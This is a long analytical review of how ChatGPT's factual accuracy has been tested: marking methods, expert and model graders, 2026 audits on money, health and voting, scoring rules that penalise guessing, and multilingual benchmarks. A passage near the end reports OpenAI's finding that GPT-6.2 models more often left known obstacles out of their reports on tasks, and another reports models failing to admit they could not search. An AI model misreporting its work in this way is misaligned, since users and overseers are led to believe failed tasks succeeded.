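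GPT-4 trails by 1.2 points on CWQ, and ChatGPT trails by 1.7 on MKQA. Errors in the automatic marking could account for either gap, so neither result shows which system is better. On KQApro, ChatGPT is 46 points behind, far more than marking errors could plausibly explain. KQApro also supplied more than half of the questions, so a single score for the whole collection would mostly have measured performance on that dataset.

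The comparison between ChatGPT and the specialised systems was uneven. Specialised systems typically look up the answer in the knowledge base, and most had trained on examples from the same dataset. ChatGPT had neither advantage, which makes its 83.7% on WQSP impressive and its lower score on KQApro less surprising. But Tan and colleagues took the specialised systems' scores from published rankings, which did not benefit from the more forgiving matching method.

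### Differences between subjects

An overall score can also hide differences between subjects. To measure these differences, Shen and colleagues drew about 10,400 questions from ten datasets and used software to group them by topic. They dropped almost half of the questions because the software could not confidently assign them to a topic. Two of the researchers then sorted the topics of the remaining 5,695 questions into eight domains: history, law, general works, medicine, social science, science, technology and recreation. Their agreement was good (a kappa of 0.74, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

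Compared with its own average, GPT-3.5 did well on recreation and technology and poorly on law and science.

| Domain | Yes/no (accuracy) | Multiple choice (accuracy) | Phrase from a text (F1) | Free answer (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recreation | +3.2 | +0.2 | +18.3 | +4.1 |
| Law | −3.2 | −1.6 | −12.0 | −4.3 |

The large gap in the third column is a difference in word overlap on questions that came with a text, so it is poor evidence that ChatGPT knew less about law. The correct phrases in legal passages may be longer or easier to reword. One of the two datasets in that column, SQuAD2, contains many questions without an answer, and GPT-3.5 scored 44% on it against 69% on the other. A domain could therefore look weak because more of its questions came from SQuAD2. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that their collection may contain too few questions on law, medicine and technology.

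To understand the errors, researchers read five answers to each of 100 questions. The most common fault was an invented fact, which appeared in 6.8% of the answers. For example, ChatGPT said that a victim of domestic violence in the United States can drop the charges, but that decision belongs to the prosecutor. GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on a sample of 1,000 questions. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-4 scored 79.0% and GPT-3.5 scored 76.6%.

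### Experts as graders

People can recognise a correct answer in unfamiliar wording and judge explanations that have no single reference answer. In *Empirical assessment of ChatGPT's answering capabilities in natural science and engineering*, Schulze Balhorn, Weber and colleagues (2023) asked experts to grade ChatGPT's replies to questions the experts had written. They contacted 900 faculty members at Delft University of Technology, and 198 took part. Each supplied an easy Bachelor-level question, a Master-level question and an open research question, which the researchers treated as PhD level.

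The researchers asked ChatGPT each of the 594 questions once, in a new chat, using the versions available from December 2022 to February 2023. The participants scored the answers from 1 to 5 on nine criteria. For scientific correctness, 3 meant "partly correct" and 4 meant "mostly correct".

| Criterion | Bachelor | Master | PhD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific correctness | 3.76 | 3.35 | 3.43 |
| Completeness | 3.51 | 2.93 | 2.85 |

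Combined ratings on the scientific criteria and others, such as critical attitude, fell significantly as the educational level of the questions rose. Ratings for correctness alone did not fall steadily, and were slightly higher for PhD questions than for Master questions. An open research question has no full answer yet, so a sensible summary of published work may be hard to call wrong. Eleven participants remarked that ChatGPT's answers to such questions listed established findings without interpreting them.

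The most frequent complaint was a lack of detail, which appeared in 91 of 355 written comments. The graders called 37 answers completely incorrect, and ChatGPT never replied that it did not know. The field of study made no significant difference.

Expert grading also has weaknesses. Only one person graded each answer, so the study could not measure how often two experts would have disagreed. The graders also knew that ChatGPT had written the answers, which may have made them harsher or more generous. Many marked some criteria as not applicable, and the degrees of freedom in the main statistical test imply that it used data from only 106 of the 198 participants. Expert grading is also slow; the Delft team took about four months to collect grades for 594 answers.

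### A second model as grader

A language model can grade much faster than a person and handles varied wording better than a word count. It receives the question, the reply and usually a reference answer with marking rules. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the research organisation ISD (Institute for Strategic Dialogue), de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) used such a grader to test six models on questions about voting in ten US states.

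For ordinary voters' questions, the grader compared each reply with a prepared reference and flagged possible errors and omissions, and seven analysts then decided the grade. For leading questions that contained a false or misleading claim, the grader assigned the grade alone. Analysts checked 5% of those grades and estimated its accuracy at 92% to 100%.

That may be good enough for common outcomes but not for rare ones. ISD reports that no model endorsed the false claims in more than 4% of its answers. If the grader misjudges as many as 8% of answers, its mistakes could outnumber the cases it is meant to count. The check was also small, since a 5% sample of the 600 answers to leading questions contains about 30.

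A grader without a reference answer is even riskier. If it learned the same falsehood in training as the model it grades, it will mark that falsehood as correct.

### Audits of 2026: money

The 2023 tests took their questions mostly from existing datasets and university courses. In 2026 several organisations tested chatbots on questions the public asks them about money, health and voting. News reports often gave a single failure rate for all the chatbots combined, which can differ greatly from ChatGPT's own.

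Three of these audits include a separate figure for ChatGPT. Saturn, a British technology firm that serves financial advisers, tested questions about money, and *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reported the results. ISD, in the study described above, and the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good both tested voting questions. NPR reported on the nonprofit's study in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), and the nonprofit published the main figures itself in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026).

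| Audit | What counted as a failure | All chatbots | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn, money (published September 2026) | Any required figure, rule, warning or deadline missing or wrong | 57% | 56% (GPT-5.6 Luna, max) |
| ISD, voting (June 2026) | An incomplete, outdated or inaccurate answer | 29% | 11% (GPT-5.5) |
| Innovating for the Public Good, voting (October 2026) | An outdated or inaccurate fact | 14% | About 10% |

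The failure rates depend heavily on the marking rule. Saturn put 121 questions to 18 models, five times each, and passed an answer only if it contained every required item. Under this rule, even a fairly good answer can fail. If a question has five requirements and a model meets each one 85% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all five only 44% of the time (0.85<sup>5</sup>), which happens to be GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate.

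More than half of the failures Saturn recorded were omissions. Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures, or roughly 3% or 4% of all answers, and outdated guidance made up 2.3% of failures. "Wrong financial answers most of the time" is therefore a misleading summary, although leaving out a deadline can cost someone as much as getting it wrong.

On average, free models failed 63% of the time and paid models 49%. The best free model was GPT-5.6 Luna, and the best paid model was Claude Opus 5, which failed 39% of the time. Difficulty mattered more than price. The average pass rate was 54% on the easiest questions and 12% on those that combined several tax rules and exact figures. Saturn's customers are advisers, who stand to gain if people distrust chatbots. That is a reason to look closely at its choice of questions and requirements, but not to dismiss the numbers.

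### Audits of 2026: health

The health results are harder to attribute to ChatGPT because they combine answers from five chatbots. Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, reports a test in which a fifth of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic".

Other researchers have used much more lenient rules. *Artificial intelligence in obstetrics and gynecology* required only that an answer be adequately complete and "more correct than incorrect", and every ChatGPT and Gemini answer on ten topics passed. An answer with one dangerous mistake among several true statements could pass that test but fail Saturn's.

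Few of these studies show how well a person would have done, but *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* compared chatbots with human experts on patients' questions about weight-loss surgery. It counted 17.3% of the experts' answers as incorrect, against 5.4% of the chatbots'. An answer could count as incorrect for leaving out key information, which may have disadvantaged brief human replies. ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 gave no incorrect answers. Those models are long out of date, but a chatbot's error rate is still hard to interpret without the error rate of the alternative.

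### Audits of 2026: voting

ChatGPT did better than the average chatbot in both voting audits. GPT-5.5 had the best score in de la Fuente and colleagues' English-language test, with 89% of its answers accurate and complete. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was second with 84%. Each model answered only 150 ordinary questions, once each, so chance could explain the difference between these two, but it could not easily explain GPT-5.5's lead over the other four models, which scored between 61% and 66%.

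Across all six models, 16% of the answers were correct but incomplete or unclear, and 12% were outdated or inaccurate. ISD deliberately chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies, where mistakes are more likely. It also queried GPT-5.5 through the API, via OpenRouter, with web search on, so voters using the ChatGPT app may have received different answers.

Innovating for the Public Good took its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. The full set had reached 151,872 answers by late October, but the failure rates in the table come from an October sample of questions on voting logistics. ChatGPT was wrong or outdated in one answer in ten. The average was higher because Claude failed in one answer in three and Copilot in one in four. Gardner also reports a narrower measure of harm, the 5.9% of answers across the seven platforms that could have misled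 a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step.

This test also led to a dispute over which interface was used. According to McQue, Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results on the web interface.

A study by the company Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 questions on the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, shows most clearly how much the definition of a failed answer can matter. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error. Both figures combine all four chatbots.

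Accuracy also depends on the task. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test in which six chatbots had to list every race and candidate for addresses across the United States. This is much harder than answering one question about a deadline, since a single invented or missing race makes the guide wrong. For an address in Missouri, ChatGPT listed a US Senate seat that was not on the ballot. Together, the six chatbots failed to name the congressional district in 48% of cases.

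A correct answer can still leave a voter without a way to check it. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) examined nearly 1,000 answers from ChatGPT and Google AI, collected between the fall of 2025 and the winter of 2026, and found that they directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. It also found that accuracy had improved but that the answers were still incomplete and inconsistent.

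OpenAI announced in a 20 October 2026 update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that data from Democracy Works, which compiles voting rules with state and local officials, was now available directly in ChatGPT. ISD's test in June came before this change, so its 89% describes an earlier version of the service. Schaul and Duncan, writing in late October, found that such partnerships had not prevented significant errors.

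## Guessing and declining to answer

When a test is scored by accuracy, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. Some guesses turn out right, so a model that guesses will tend to score higher than an otherwise identical one that declines to answer instead. Users may prefer the model that declines, because "I don't know" prompts them to check another source, while they may not notice a wrong answer.

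### Three scores for the same answers

Suppose two models are given the same 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 55 right and 10 wrong, and declines the other 35.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right answers out of 100) | 60% | 55% |
| Net score (one point off per wrong answer) | 20 | 45 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all non-correct responses | 100% (40 of 40) | 22% (10 of 45) |

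Model A does better than B on accuracy but worse on the other two measures. Taking off one point per error is arbitrary, but a much smaller penalty would also put B ahead. With a penalty of k points per error, A scores 60 − 40k and B scores 55 − 10k, so B leads when k is more than one sixth. A gives five more right answers than B, but also 30 more wrong ones. Someone who checks every answer might accept the extra errors, but someone who acts on the answers without checking them probably should not.

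Testers often call the last measure the hallucination rate. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement. The rate shows what a model does when it fails to give the correct answer, but not how often it fails. A model that declined all 100 questions would have a perfect rate of 0%, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy.

### Questions that have no answer

Of the 5,695 questions that Shen and colleagues used, 410 were unanswerable. Most of these were reading comprehension questions from SQuAD2, but others had no known answer. For example, the composer of the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" is unknown, but ChatGPT named Mozart.

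GPT-3.5 identified 26.63% of the unanswerable questions, and GPT-4 identified 14.29%. GPT-4 was tested on a random sample of 1,000 questions, which would contain about 72 unanswerable ones, so its score has a margin of error of roughly eight points either way. GPT-4 probably did worse, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

GPT-4 also wrongly declined fewer answerable questions, 0.28% compared with 1.69% for GPT-3.5. It was therefore more likely to answer any question, but not necessarily worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The percentages imply that GPT-3.5 declined about 109 unanswerable questions and 89 answerable ones, so nearly half of its refusals were wrong. GPT-4 declined about 10 unanswerable questions and 3 answerable ones.

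Shen and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to act as an expert who refuses unanswerable questions, but this helped only a little. The model identified 29.36% of these questions, less than three percentage points more than without the instruction. Almost all the other roles they tried made it decline fewer.

When GPT-3.5 refused answerable questions, it most often replied that the information was not mentioned, rather than that it lacked the knowledge. Shen and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may be dishonest about its limits. That reading seems too strong, because many of the questions came with a text or a list of options, and "not mentioned" is the natural thing to say about a text. For the same reason, the test mostly measured whether the models noticed a gap in a passage, and it is weaker evidence on whether they could recognise gaps in their own knowledge.

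### Why training and grading reward guesses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace guessing to both stages of a model's training. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. In May 2025 they asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Without searching the web, it gave a plausible title and a year, both wrong. Asked three times for Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates, although the prompt told it to answer only if it knew.

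A model first learns to imitate a huge collection of text, in a stage called pretraining that produces a base model. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will make errors even if every statement in that text is true. A model can learn the patterns of spelling, but no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday, so a model that has not seen the date cannot work it out.

The proof turns writing into a yes/no test. Half of the test statements are true ones from the training text and half are random plausible errors. A statement counts as "valid" if the base model gives it a probability above a set threshold, and the share of statements that this rule sorts wrongly is the misclassification rate. The base model's own error rate then obeys

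error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements / number of possible errors) − δ

The last two terms are usually small. There are far more wrong birthdays than right ones, and δ, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies, shrinks during pretraining. If a model misclassifies 10% of the statements, at least about 20% of what it writes should therefore be wrong.

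The paper gives a more concrete estimate for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the number of facts that appear only once indicates how many others never appear at all.

The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant and could teach it to decline. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, while "I don't know" scores zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked every answer either right or wrong and gave no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale but may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains false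 statements.

Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to announce the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

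p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so a model scores highest on average if it answers only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (misprinted as 2 in the paper) and 9 points at t = 0.9.

The net scores of 20 and 45 in the 100-question example assume t = 0.5. At t = 0.9, A would score −300 and B −35, so even B would score higher by declining every question. If B were given the threshold in advance, it could withhold its least confident answers and keep the rest. This is why Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often declines may score higher or lower than one that rarely does, depending on a number that neither could take into account.

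They also want the penalty built into established benchmarks. Hallucination tests already exist, but a company that trains its models to do well on the main leaderboards has little reason to lose points there by having the models decline to answer.

### Objections

The proof applies to base models, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. The proof therefore does not show that a finished product such as ChatGPT has to hallucinate.

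Another difficulty is defining a fact. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier theory by Kalai and Vempala has no notion of truth and treats a statement as a fact if it belongs to the body of text from which the training data come. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore "hallucinate" by stating something true that Wikipedia omits. The 2025 paper partly meets this objection by separating valid statements from errors, and it adds questions and "I don't know" replies, which the earlier theory left out. It still assumes error-free training text, but errors in real text should make a base model worse, so the lower limit on its error rate still holds.

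There is less evidence for the claim about grading. Kalai and colleagues show that guessing is the best strategy under right-or-wrong marking, but they do not train models under different marking rules and compare the results. OpenAI also chooses what its own training rewards, so it could reward caution without waiting for the leaderboards to change.

The remedy depends on the model estimating fairly accurately how likely it is to be right. If it is 90% confident in answers that are right half the time, it will keep answering at t = 0.75 and losing points. A penalty during training could improve its estimates, but adding a sentence to the instructions may not.

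A single penalty also treats all errors alike, so a wrong film date loses as many points as a wrong drug dose. Kalai and colleagues concede this and call penalties matched to real harm impractical. Their categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" fit long answers poorly, since a biography may contain one false sentence among twenty true ones. They also fit poorly when a model hedges or asks a question instead of declining outright.

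Kalai and colleagues argue that web search reduces hallucinations, but that right-or-wrong marking still rewards guessing whenever the search finds nothing convincing.

### Current models on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers. Its questions test a model's stored knowledge of business, law, health, software and other fields. The Stanford comparison of the API with the chat interface took its expert-level questions from this benchmark. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports accuracy, a net score from −100 to 100, and the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis counts partly correct answers, like refusals, as neither right nor wrong.

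The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 models had a net score above zero when the benchmark appeared in November 2025. A model that declined every question would have scored zero, so most of the models would have done better by declining them all. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points, mainly because of its accuracy.

GPT-6.2 Astra still guesses often. At maximum reasoning effort, its hallucination rate was 59%, and that of the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol was 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, not among all its answers. If Astra got 65 of every 100 questions right (an assumed figure), it would have answered about 21 of the other 35 wrongly.

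Google's current models guess much less. In the standings published before GPT-6.2 came out, Artificial Analysis gives a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Carbon also had the highest net score, 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model and answered 68% of questions correctly, but its net score was 46, which implies 22 wrong answers per 100 questions.

| Per 100 questions (rounded) | Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort | Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort |
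|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 59 |
| Wrong | 22 | 5 |
| Declined or partly right | 10 | 37 |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

These two models resemble A and B in the invented example. Claude gave nine more right answers than Gemini and about 17 more wrong ones.

OpenAI's models have improved over a longer period. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose by four points. GPT-6.2 Astra later had a higher rate, 59%. In October 2026, between the two tests, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so part of the increase may come from the new question set.

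More reasoning does not reliably help. In standings from before that revision, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra a net score of 44 at high reasoning effort and 43 at the next higher setting.

The same company has also tried something close to what Kalai and colleagues proposed. When GPT-5.2 was the leading model, the company replaced three older tests in its main ranking, the Intelligence Index, with a new set that included AA-Omniscience, as The Decoder reports. The change had no quick effect on OpenAI's models, since the later GPT-5.6 Sol still had a rate of 92%. The rate fell to 51% with the next generation, but there is no evidence that the ranking caused the fall.

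### Why a model can know more and guess more

Recalling an answer and judging whether to give one are separate abilities. A model learns facts mostly in pretraining, while post-training strongly affects how confident it must be before it answers. A company can therefore improve one ability without the other. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%, while Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. Later, the lowest rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that is very unlikely to have learned the most facts.

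Guessing also makes a model look more knowledgeable than it is. If model A in the first example is model B with guesses added, its five extra right answers are luck, but a test that reports only accuracy would count them as knowledge.

The hallucination rate can rise even when a model gives no more wrong answers, so a rise is a warning only if the number of wrong answers has risen too. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 20. Its rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%. A new version correctly answers 15 of the questions that the old one declined, and nothing else changes. With 75 right, 20 wrong and 5 declined, its rate is 20 out of 25, or 80%. Yet the new version is better for every user, and its net score is 55 instead of 40.

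### OpenAI's own factuality tests

OpenAI tests its models on conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a factual error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes measuring how often the new reply contains any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at the fastest settings. The Next Web (2026) reports that its hallucination rate in OpenAI's testing fell from 12.2% to 4.2%.

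That figure is not comparable to the 51% from AA-Omniscience, which leaves out every question the model got right. The test of flagged conversations also does not show how often ChatGPT errs in ordinary use. OpenAI warns that it chose cases especially prone to errors, so everyday rates should be much lower.

The test may also favor new models because its conversations were chosen for containing an earlier model's mistake. A new model with the same overall error rate would make some of its mistakes in other conversations, so it would look better on this test. This effect could especially distort the second measure, because a model can avoid the flagged error and make a different one. AA-Omniscience does not select questions this way, so the improvement there makes it more likely that the progress is real.

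Another test in the same system card measures something closer to abstention. OpenAI gave the models tasks that would normally require a web search, but without a working search tool, and checked whether they admitted in their final replies that they couldn't search. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

The relevant result for GPT-6.2 concerns reports on work, not factual questions. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from their reports on a task. A user who receives such a report may think a task is finished when part of it has failed.

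## The same questions in other languages

Most of the scores so far come from questions in English. English makes up about 46% of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that supplies much of the text used to train language models. German makes up 5.9% and Hindi only 0.16%, even though Hindi has more than four times as many speakers as German. *ChatGPT Beyond English* (Lai, Ngo and colleagues, 2023) groups languages by these shares, from high-resource languages such as German to extremely low-resource ones such as Swahili. A model has less text to learn from in a low-resource language, so testers expect weaker answers there.

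### Translated and native questions

Testers can translate an existing set of questions or collect questions written in each language. Translation gives every language the same questions, so no language gets a harder set. XQuAD, for example, consists of 1,190 English questions about short passages and their translations into ten languages. But a poor translation can make a question unclear, and the subject matter still reflects the place where the questions were first written. A good score on a Swahili translation of an American test reveals little about whether a model knows Kenyan traffic law. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) classes three translated versions of MMLU, the test of academic subjects, as US-centric.

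Native questions, taken from sources such as national exams and driving tests, cover what local people need to know. But the German set may be harder than the Swahili set, so the difference in scores does not measure the effect of language. Romanou and colleagues combined the two methods by collecting about 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages from 86 countries and having GPT-5.5 translate every question into English. Comparing a question with its translation keeps the subject matter the same.

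### What a wrong answer can mean

If ChatGPT's answer to a question in Hindi is marked wrong, it may lack the fact, it may have misunderstood the question, or the marking may be mistaken. Rabindranath Tagore, as the poet is known in English, is Rabindranath Thakur in Hindi, and marking software that accepts only the English form would reject a correct answer. Asking the same question in English and Hindi narrows down the cause.

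| English | Hindi | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model knows the fact and can use it in both languages |
| Right | Wrong | The model misunderstood the Hindi question or could not recall the fact in Hindi, or the marking rejected a correct reply |
| Wrong | Right | The model learned the fact from Hindi text, or the English translation lost something |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model lacks the fact, or the answer key is wrong |

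Some right answers are lucky guesses, so only the pattern over many questions is informative. Someone has to read the replies to tell whether the model misunderstood a question or its answer was marked wrongly. Testers can also check the wording of the questions. For *XLGoBench* (2026), a set of algorithmic puzzles in seven languages, researchers translated the puzzles from the lowest-scoring languages back into English and compared the results with those for the English originals. If a model does well on the retranslated puzzles, the translation probably did not cause its errors in the other language.

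### ChatGPT's scores in 13 languages

Tan and colleagues matched full-sentence replies against lists of accepted names. About 12,000 of their questions were in languages other than English or had versions in several languages. They count Brazilian Portuguese separately. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Language | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 66.49 | 66.09 |
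| Dutch | 65.05 | 69.72 |
| German | 62.54 | 73.91 |
| French | 62.19 | 62.00 |
| Spanish | 61.87 | 57.69 |
| Romanian | 59.55 | 63.41 |
| Italian | 58.96 | 73.91 |
| Portuguese | 52.64 | 52.25 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 50.00 | 66.67 |
| Chinese | 33.46 | 44.62 |
| Russian | 32.24 | 49.58 |
| Persian | 22.03 | 31.71 |
| Hindi | 21.48 | 25.00 |

ChatGPT scored at least 50% in every language written in the Latin alphabet and at most 33% in the other four. The amount of text online cannot fully explain this gap, because Russian makes up slightly more of Common Crawl than German, yet ChatGPT scored about half as high in Russian.

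Marking errors may have contributed, because the software that picks out noun phrases may work less well in Persian or Chinese. Wikidata may also list fewer alternative names in some languages. Russian names change their endings depending on their role in the sentence, so a correct name may not match the listed form. The 2.71% error rate that Tan and colleagues measured does not rule this out, because it is an average over all languages and only about 6% of their questions came from the multilingual sets. Even frequent errors in Persian would barely have affected it.

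Two other results suggest that much of the gap was real. Under the same marking, GPT-4 scored 11 points higher than ChatGPT in Chinese and 17 in Russian, so the marking alone does not explain ChatGPT's low scores. Lai and colleagues also found large gaps on multiple-choice questions, which are marked without phrase matching.

ChatGPT probably answered different questions in Chinese than in English, so part of the 33-point gap between its scores in the two languages may come from the questions. The older models' scores in English, German and Italian all fit a set of 558 questions to the second decimal place, but their Chinese scores fit a set of 768 instead.

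### Was GPT-4's progress slowing?

GPT-4 did not beat ChatGPT in English, French, Spanish or Portuguese, and Tan and colleagues took this to mean that progress in multilingual ability might be slowing. There is reason to doubt this, because GPT-4 must have answered a different number of questions from the other models. It scored 73.91% in both German and Italian, which is not a possible score on 558 questions, since 412 correct answers would give 73.84% and 413 would give 74.01%.

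The table gives only percentages, but they suggest a sample of roughly 115 questions per language rather than 23. GPT-4's English score of 66.09% is impossible with fewer than 115 questions. The score of 73.91% could come from 17 correct answers out of 23, but it also matches 85 out of 115.

With 115 questions, each score has a margin of error of about plus or minus nine points. GPT-4's four shortfalls ranged from 0.2 to 4.2 points, well within that margin. Across the 13 rows, GPT-4 gained an average of 6.8 points over ChatGPT, while ChatGPT had gained 5.7 points over its predecessor, GPT-3.5 v3. These figures are not evidence of a slowdown. Tan and colleagues also suggest that training on images helped GPT-4 in some languages, but chance could account for much of the pattern they wanted to explain.

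### Understanding a language and writing it

*A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT on Reasoning, Hallucination, and Interactivity* (Bang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the 15 December 2022 version could tell if short texts expressed positive or negative feelings. ChatGPT got 84% right in English, 80% in Indonesian, 78% in Javanese and 56% in Buginese, a language of Indonesia with very little text online. According to Lai and colleagues, the samples contained at most 50 texts per language, so the first three scores could differ by chance, but Buginese was clearly worse. ChatGPT never recognised the Javanese texts as Javanese, although it usually judged the feelings in them correctly.

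Bang and colleagues also had native speakers check translations of 30 sentences in each direction.

| Language | Correct into English | Correct from English |
|---|---|---|
| French | 29 | 25 |
| Indonesian | 28 | 19 |
| Chinese | 24 | 14 |
| Korean | 22 | 12 |
| Sundanese | 9 | 0 |
| Javanese | 7 | 6 |

For all six languages, ChatGPT translated into English better than it translated from English. So a user who asked a question in Korean might have received a bad answer even if ChatGPT understood the question and knew the fact.

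### Instructions in English

Lai and colleagues ran a much larger test in March and early April 2023, with seven tasks and 37 languages. They kept each question in its own language but gave the instructions either in English or in the language of the question. In XQuAD, ChatGPT had to answer with a phrase from a passage. X-CSQA tested everyday knowledge with five-option multiple-choice questions. In XNLI, ChatGPT had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In each cell below, the first score is with English instructions and the second is with instructions in the question's language.

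| Language | XQuAD (F1) | X-CSQA (accuracy) | XNLI (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74.9 | 75.0 | 70.2 |
| German | 65.8 / 65.8 | 52.6 / 61.0 | 64.5 / 51.1 |
| Spanish | 65.8 / 69.1 | 53.3 / 62.5 | 65.8 / 47.4 |
| Chinese | 42.3 / 20.8 | 50.2 / 42.5 | 58.2 / 35.5 |
| Hindi | 37.8 / 22.9 | 41.1 / 38.6 | 48.8 / 5.6 |
| Average of all languages tested | 53.5 / 47.4 | 47.8 / 51.9 | 57.0 / 37.3 |

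English instructions raised the average on XQuAD and XNLI but lowered it on X-CSQA, where German, French and Spanish scores were 8 to 11 points higher with instructions in the same language as the questions. Lai and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT understood the task better in English. The Hindi score on XNLI was only 5.6%, when random guessing among three answers would get about 33%, probably because most replies did not contain a label that the scoring software could read. The researchers used machine translation for the non-English instructions, which may have made the required format less clear.

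The Chinese scores on XQuAD point to another marking problem. With Chinese instructions, 20.5% of the answers matched exactly and the F1 score was almost the same, at 20.8%. In Spanish, the same setting gave 40.5% exact matches and an F1 of 69.1%. The standard scoring program uses spaces to separate words, but Chinese is written without them, so a reply with one extra character could get an F1 of zero instead of partial credit.

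ChatGPT did worst on fill-in-the-blank questions from Wikipedia in 11 Indian languages. Each question had four options, so random guessing would score 25%. ChatGPT averaged 34.1% with instructions in English and 26.1% with instructions in the local language. In Kannada, its score was 42.0% with English instructions but 12.9% with Kannada ones. The lower score is so far below chance that unreadable replies are the likely cause.

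### GPT-5 and later models

Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 at its low reasoning setting on their native exam questions. It averaged 77.5% across the 91 languages and 71.3% on English translations of the same questions. The difference depended on the kind of knowledge tested.

| Kind of question | Example | Original language | English translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer everywhere | Mathematics | 78.7% | 76.0% |
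| Answer depends on the country | Speed limits | 76.2% | 71.6% |
| Well-documented facts about a place | Major historical events | 86.1% | 82.5% |
| Facts found mainly in local sources | Traditional instruments | 72.5% | 63.4% |

Translating a question into English before asking GPT-5.5 makes the answer slightly worse on average. The translation may lose information. For example, a question in Italian about "the" speed limit implies Italy, but the English version may not. Scores fell by only 2.7 points on mathematics and similar subjects but by 9.1 on local facts, which suggests that GPT-5.5 recalls some facts more easily in the language it learned them in. Most of the open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, did better in English. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 54.5% in the original languages and 59.2% in English, so its trouble with the languages apparently outweighed anything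 the translation lost.

For Hindi, the gap with English now looks small on at least one demanding test. *mmJEE-Eval* (2025) uses English and Hindi versions of questions from JEE Advanced, an Indian entrance exam in the sciences. GPT-5 answered 7.0% of the questions correctly in English but not in Hindi, and 3.6% in Hindi but not in English, so its accuracy was 3.4 points higher in English. In the 2023 test by Tan and colleagues, which required recall of facts, ChatGPT's gap between languages was 45 points. The two results can't be compared directly because the exam requires problem-solving, but a 45-point gap would have shown up in the exam too.

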